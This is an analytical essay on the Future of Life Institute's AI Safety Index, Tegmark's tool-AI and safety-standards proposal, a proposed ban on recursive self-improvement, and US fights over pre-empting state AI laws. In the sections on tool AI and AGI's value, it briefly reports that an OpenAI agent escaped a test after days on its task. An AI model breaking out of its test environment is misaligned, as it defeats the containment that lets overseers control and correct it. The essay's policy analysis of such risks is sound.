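But the index does not show that China is the cause. Anthropic's argument applies to any developer that might overtake it, and its closest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are American. If the United States and China stopped racing, these companies would still compete with each other and have the same reason to weaken their pledges, unless a law bound them all.

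Competition has sometimes improved safety, too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Anthropic now promises to make a serious effort to match any rival's safeguards that work better than its own, if the cost is similar.

The grades do not show the decline that worried the panel most. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition, and its grade for Existential Safety rose from D to D+. Meta's grade for its framework also rose, from D+ to C-, after the company removed its rule about stopping. The experts gave credit for the new frameworks because they are more detailed than the old ones.

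The panel wants companies to keep their pledges to pause regardless of what their competitors do. If Tegmark was right that nobody can pause alone, no company will do this voluntarily.

### Criticisms of the index

The index may reward companies for disclosing safety measures as much as for taking them. In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered FLI's survey took the top five places. Meta did not answer in December 2025 and came sixth, then answered the next survey and came fourth. xAI answered in December but not the next time, and fell from fourth to seventh. Companies that care more about safety may be more willing to answer, so this does not prove that answering improved their rankings. But FLI admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies are telling the truth. It also cannot assess some important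 precautions, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

Chinese companies are at a particular disadvantage in the grading. When Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received failing grades in July 2025, FLI explained that self-governance and information-sharing are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. FLI now gives the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules to take into account.

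Mistral, the French company that came last in 2026, objected that the index penalises open models. Its customers can download its models, adapt them and add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral told Axios that it is also risky for a few companies to decide what is safe "behind closed doors" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection to the index is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards. But FLI's main advice to Mistral was to publish a safety framework, take existential risk seriously and do better on safety tests, all of which it could do without closing its models.

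Axios also pointed out that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. Krueger and Sneha Revanur, who have served on every panel, run organisations concerned with AI risk or regulation. FLI also lobbies for laws that would restrict the companies it grades. One of the 37 indicators it grades them on is whether they have endorsed FLI's own 2025 statement against superintelligence, which measures agreement with FLI rather than safety.

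FLI replies that it chose the experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, which is why it favoured academics over people from industry for the first edition. This reduces financial conflicts but not the influence of strong opinions, and FLI accepts that the experts' backgrounds affect their judgement. It publishes the evidence it gives them, so a sceptic can check it and grade the companies again. A strict panel would probably lower everyone's grades without changing the order much, which makes the ranking more reliable than the letter grades. FLI also doesn't seem to be punishing its opponents, since Anthropic has come first every time even though Tegmark has attacked the company's strategy.

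The grades are also weak evidence of how likely a company is to lose control of its AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that they do not certify that a company's models are safe in use. The danger depends on what a model can do as well as on how careful its developer is, so a careful company with the most powerful model could be more dangerous than a careless one with a weak model. FLI gives Anthropic its highest grade but also describes it as arguably "the leading driver of the superintelligence race".

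FLI hopes that the index will create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. Tegmark told Axios that it was already affecting their internal discussions, and that the number of companies answering the survey "shows that they care". There is some evidence for this. In July 2025 FLI advised Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, and a year later Anthropic had done so, although new state laws on whistleblowing may have helped. But during that year Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause and Meta dropped its rule about stopping, and a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by not building its next model. Tegmark had already concluded in July 2025 that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and that only legally binding standards would work.

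## Tool AI, binding safety standards and the fight over state AI laws

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark proposed that each country go "full steam ahead" with tool AI and let companies sell any AI that meets binding national safety standards. His examples of tool AI include systems that help find new drugs, drive cars or tailor lessons to a student. He also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons.

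### How the standards would work

Tegmark wants stricter rules for riskier AI systems, just as governments control fentanyl but not hammers. A company would have to show with numbers that a powerful system is safe enough before selling it, as makers of drugs, jet engines and reactors already do, and regulators would not have to prove that the system is dangerous.

AGI would fail the safety standards for now, because nobody knows how to control it. Tegmark compares it to a drug awaiting approval, but he would restrict its development as well as its sale, as governments do with bioengineering that could cause a pandemic. He expects these restrictions to encourage research on control, since a company that solved the problem could make great profits. If solving it takes another couple of decades, he thinks AGI will be worth the wait.

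No country would need a treaty to begin setting AI safety rules. Governments adopted safety rules for drugs and aircraft out of self-interest, and their regulators later shared information and made it easier for companies to get exports approved. Tegmark expects AI rules to spread in the same way. Joint pressure from the United States and China would then stop companies from moving to places with weak or corrupt governments to avoid the rules.

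Tegmark illustrates the gap in current law by comparing AI companies to a sandwich shop. He told Democracy Now! that a New York health inspector who found 18 rats in his kitchen could stop him selling sandwiches. But if Tegmark said he would instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that makes bioweapons for terrorists and superintelligent robots he could not control, the inspector would have to say it was all legal. Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, had made the same comparison in TIME in November 2025. He called an exemption for AI companies "corporate welfare" in a passage that the Future of Life Institute (2025) reprinted in its newsletter.

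The story exaggerates how little AI is regulated. California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to take safety measures, and people can sue after a product hurts someone. Megan Garcia, for example, sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. But Tegmark is right about the main difference, which is that no federal inspector can keep an AI model off the market until its maker shows that it is safe.

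### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In the same interview Tegmark called for a "red line" under which "nobody is allowed to do recursive self-improvement". He likened the practice to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In September 2026 Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of the most advanced models. He wanted pressure on AI companies to "immediately limit" self-improvement, a milder demand than the ban Tegmark proposed.

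A ban would have to define where self-improvement starts. If it covered only AI that builds its successor with no human help, a company could automate nearly all of its research and keep a few people involved. But banning any use of AI in making AI would stop programmers from using ordinary coding assistants. Legislators would need a threshold in between, such as a limit on how much research AI may do before a person has to approve the next step.

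Some critics doubt that self-improvement is close, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. If they are right, a ban would have little effect on the companies. Others oppose a ban on principle. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), wants self-improvement open to as many people as possible because he fears the power of a company that keeps it to itself. He added that a leading laboratory that really wanted to slow down could stop using its best model for AI research and let everyone else use it.

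### What counts as a tool?

One reader of *The Hopium Wars* agreed with Tegmark until he got to tool AI. He said most people would take the phrase to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing unless someone picks it up. Tegmark's definition requires only that people can control the system, so it could include an agent that works on its own. The reader thought "tool AI" was just a new name for safe AI, with too little detail for anyone to act on. Another reader said the definition begged the question, because the dispute is about whether people can control such systems.

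Tegmark replied that he had deliberately included control in the definition. A system without a numerical guarantee would not meet the standard, so its release would be illegal. Governments already limit who may use products that are controllable but can still cause great harm, such as plastic explosives.

This is a reasonable way to write a law, and it is no more circular than testing drugs to decide which are safe enough, as regulators already do. But what the law allows would depend on the test. A company could easily show that people can control AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else. There is no agreed way to show this for a general assistant, so going full steam ahead with tool AI could mean allowing almost everything or almost nothing.

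General-purpose agents are the hardest to classify. One reader asked whether the West should give up on the whole line of research behind o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Calling it a tool seemed a stretch to the reader, who could not see how anyone would give a confident numerical guarantee for it or its successors. Tegmark's reply addressed a different point. The question is more pressing now because the OpenAI agent that escaped in July had been working on its task for four and a half days.

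In his July interview, Tegmark said companies should not release new systems until they had shown, for example, that the systems do not cause children to kill themselves. A company might show that for a chatbot without being able to prove anything about controlling AGI. Another of his readers suggested a much narrower tool, a program that answers a question from the data it already has and then shuts down. Inspectors could check such a program more easily, but allowing only programs of this kind would rule out agents.

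Controllable AI could also help someone build the uncontrollable kind. A reader warned that even a harmless "superassistant" would be "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark answered that sensible standards would ban unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones. He asked what standards the reader would propose, since many politicians wanted to know. His later proposal to ban recursive self-improvement addresses part of this problem, because the ban would restrict what people do with a model even if the model had met the standards.

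The reader who expected AGI to run on home computers within about ten years thought enforcement would become intolerable, because governments would have to confiscate powerful personal machines, block encrypted internet traffic and inspect each other's secret military sites. Tegmark wants the United States and China to press other countries, which would help with companies that move abroad but not with someone working at home. While AGI still needs huge data centres, a law aimed at the few companies that own them would cover most of the likely builders. His plan therefore looks better as a way to gain a decade or so than as a permanent solution.

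### Does AGI add much?

Tegmark wrote in 2024 that AGI "does not add much value at the present time" beyond what tool AI could deliver. The best examples of AI's value to science were then narrow systems such as AlphaFold, whose makers had just won a Nobel Prize. General-purpose agents now produce major results in mathematics and science. In an interview clip that Democracy Now! played in July 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a chatbot's original proof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures "the thin end of a wedge". Agents have since solved much harder problems.

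Tegmark could answer that none of these systems is AGI by his definition, so great discoveries do not require AGI. That is true, but the discoveries came from making AI more general and more independent, which is also how companies are trying to reach AGI. If he counts agents as tools, his claim still holds, but tool AI then includes the kind of system that broke out of OpenAI's test. If he excludes agents, his plan would mean giving up far more than he suggested in 2024.

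His case does not depend on the claim, however, because he also argued that the extra value of AGI would not justify risking permanent loss of control. Someone who shares his view of the risk could accept a large loss from waiting, though that loss might include people who die of diseases that AGI would have cured.

### Pre-emption and the case for it

The US Congress can block or replace state laws on a subject, which is called pre-emption, because federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so most of the binding rules on American AI companies come from the states. Like the industry, Tegmark wants national standards. They disagree mainly about how strict those standards should be and whether states should have to stop regulating before the standards exist.

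Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* gives a typical case for pre-emption. A company might train a model in Ohio and sell it in Arizona, while a developer in Massachusetts refines it. Large companies can afford to follow 50 sets of rules, but start-ups, non-profit laboratories and academic researchers often cannot. The group adds that nobody would expect each state to set its own aviation safety standards. There is also a democratic argument that if companies find it easiest to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, California's legislators end up making rules for Texans who did not elect them.

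Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by AI investors and executives, also argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026). Trump, who also worries about coming second to China, wrote in November 2025 that the United States must have "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork".

Cost is a good argument against many different state laws, but legislators can spare small companies by applying the rules only to the largest developers. The argument about China is stronger against Tegmark's plan, which could delay new models for years, than against a state law on chatbots for children. The comparison with aviation helps Tegmark as much as his opponents, since the federal government both stops states from regulating aircraft and prohibits an aircraft from flying until its maker has met federal safety standards.

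### Four attempts to block state laws

The first attempt to block state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium that supporters put into the 2025 budget bill, offered no federal standards in return. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a briefing paper against the moratorium, warned that it would block even lawsuits over deaths caused by AI. Alliance for the Future said this was wrong, because states could still have enforced general laws on safety and child protection. The text exempted general laws only if they treated AI in the same way as other systems with "comparable functions". The briefing paper argued that AI usually replaces a person, so there would often be no such system. Courts would have had to settle the question. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

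Republicans tried again that November to pre-empt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). One plan was to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. FLI gave its newsletter readers a form for asking their representatives to oppose the plan, and the attempt failed.

In December Trump issued an executive order instead. A draft that leaked in November would have set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. Speaking for FLI in *Statement*, Jones (2026) called the order an "end-run around Congress" and "fairly weak" without legislation behind it. Events have mostly supported that view. By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News'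 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations that again included pre-emption of state AI laws. Kleinman called them "another handout to Big Tech". He also accused David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, of trying to block a child safety bill in Utah, although the White House had promised not to obstruct such laws. But he objected specifically to pre-emption "without meaningful guardrails", so FLI might accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it were strict enough.

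Congress has since moved a little in that direction. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the four leading American developers would have faced an audit every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

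In July, Obernolte and Trahan backed a second bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national rules on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors' summary, as given in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), does not mention the central requirement of Tegmark's plan, that developers prove a model safe before releasing it.

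In September, Congress was still far from agreement and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither pre-emption of state AI laws nor national safety standards. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and will take over in January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

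### FLI's campaigns

FLI has meanwhile tried to build public support. Its October 2025 statement is a short version of Tegmark's plan, praising AI tools before opposing superintelligence. More than 100,000 people had signed by November, and the early signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The blogger thezvi wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed because the risk of everyone dying should be very low, though not zero, before anyone builds superintelligence.

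In February 2026 FLI launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on it, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The advertisements praise the hands that built America and warn against replacing workers with machines. The launch also featured Megan Garcia. Threats to jobs and children are easier to explain to voters than loss of control, but a legislator could respond to them by passing a law on companion chatbots and do nothing about AGI.

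The Pro-Human Declaration followed in March. Tegmark helped coordinate it, and its supporters included Bannon, progressives, trade unions and religious groups. Its 34 principles cover keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrated power, protecting human experience and liberty, and holding companies accountable, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). In September, FLI brought more than 650 people to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. That month, world leaders at the United Nations called for more caution in the race to superintelligence. FLI welcomed the call but asked for practical measures.

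### Who spent more?

The industry began with far more money than FLI's campaign. Leading the Future had about $100 million when it launched in August 2025. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Its non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* noted.

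In the 2026 congressional elections, however, supporters of regulation spent more. The election figures below come from Gage and exclude lobbying. They cover super PACs, which can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

| Group | What it wants | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-industry super PACs, mainly Leading the Future | One federal law that overrides state laws | $27.9 million on elections |
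| Super PACs that favour regulation | Stronger safeguards | $44.4 million on elections |
| Build American AI | Federal regulation instead of state regulation | $10 million campaign launched in November 2025 |
| FLI's Protect What's Human | Federal and state safety rules | Up to $8 million planned |

Much of the money supporting regulation came from people FLI disagrees with. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, one of the main pro-regulation networks, has significant backing from Anthropic. Public First shares FLI's wish for stronger safeguards, but Tegmark opposes Anthropic's plan to stay ahead of China.

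Spending did not reliably win elections for either side. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

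### What FLI can take credit for

Two days after the elections, Kleinman (2026) said in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said voters had backed candidates who ran on regulating AI and punished those who took Silicon Valley's money. On election night, voters had also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

The evidence on Congress is weaker. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, thought it unclear how much AI had affected those races. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named corruption or the cost of living. Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills and have no opinion on superintelligence.

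FLI opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws. So far Congress has not blocked these laws, and states continue to pass them. FLI has not secured national standards that companies must meet before release, a ban on superintelligence or a red line on recursive self-improvement.

It is much harder to show that FLI caused the successes. Forty state attorneys general and various consumer and children's groups opposed the moratorium in 2025. Some Republicans also worried about losing their own child safety laws. The vote against the moratorium was 99 to 1, too wide a margin to depend on one organisation. FLI asked its supporters to lobby against the defence bill amendment, but many others opposed it too, and nobody has shown that FLI changed any votes.

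FLI brought together unlikely allies and put its argument before a large audience. It can also point to one modest result in Florida. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI, both aimed at dangerous companion apps.
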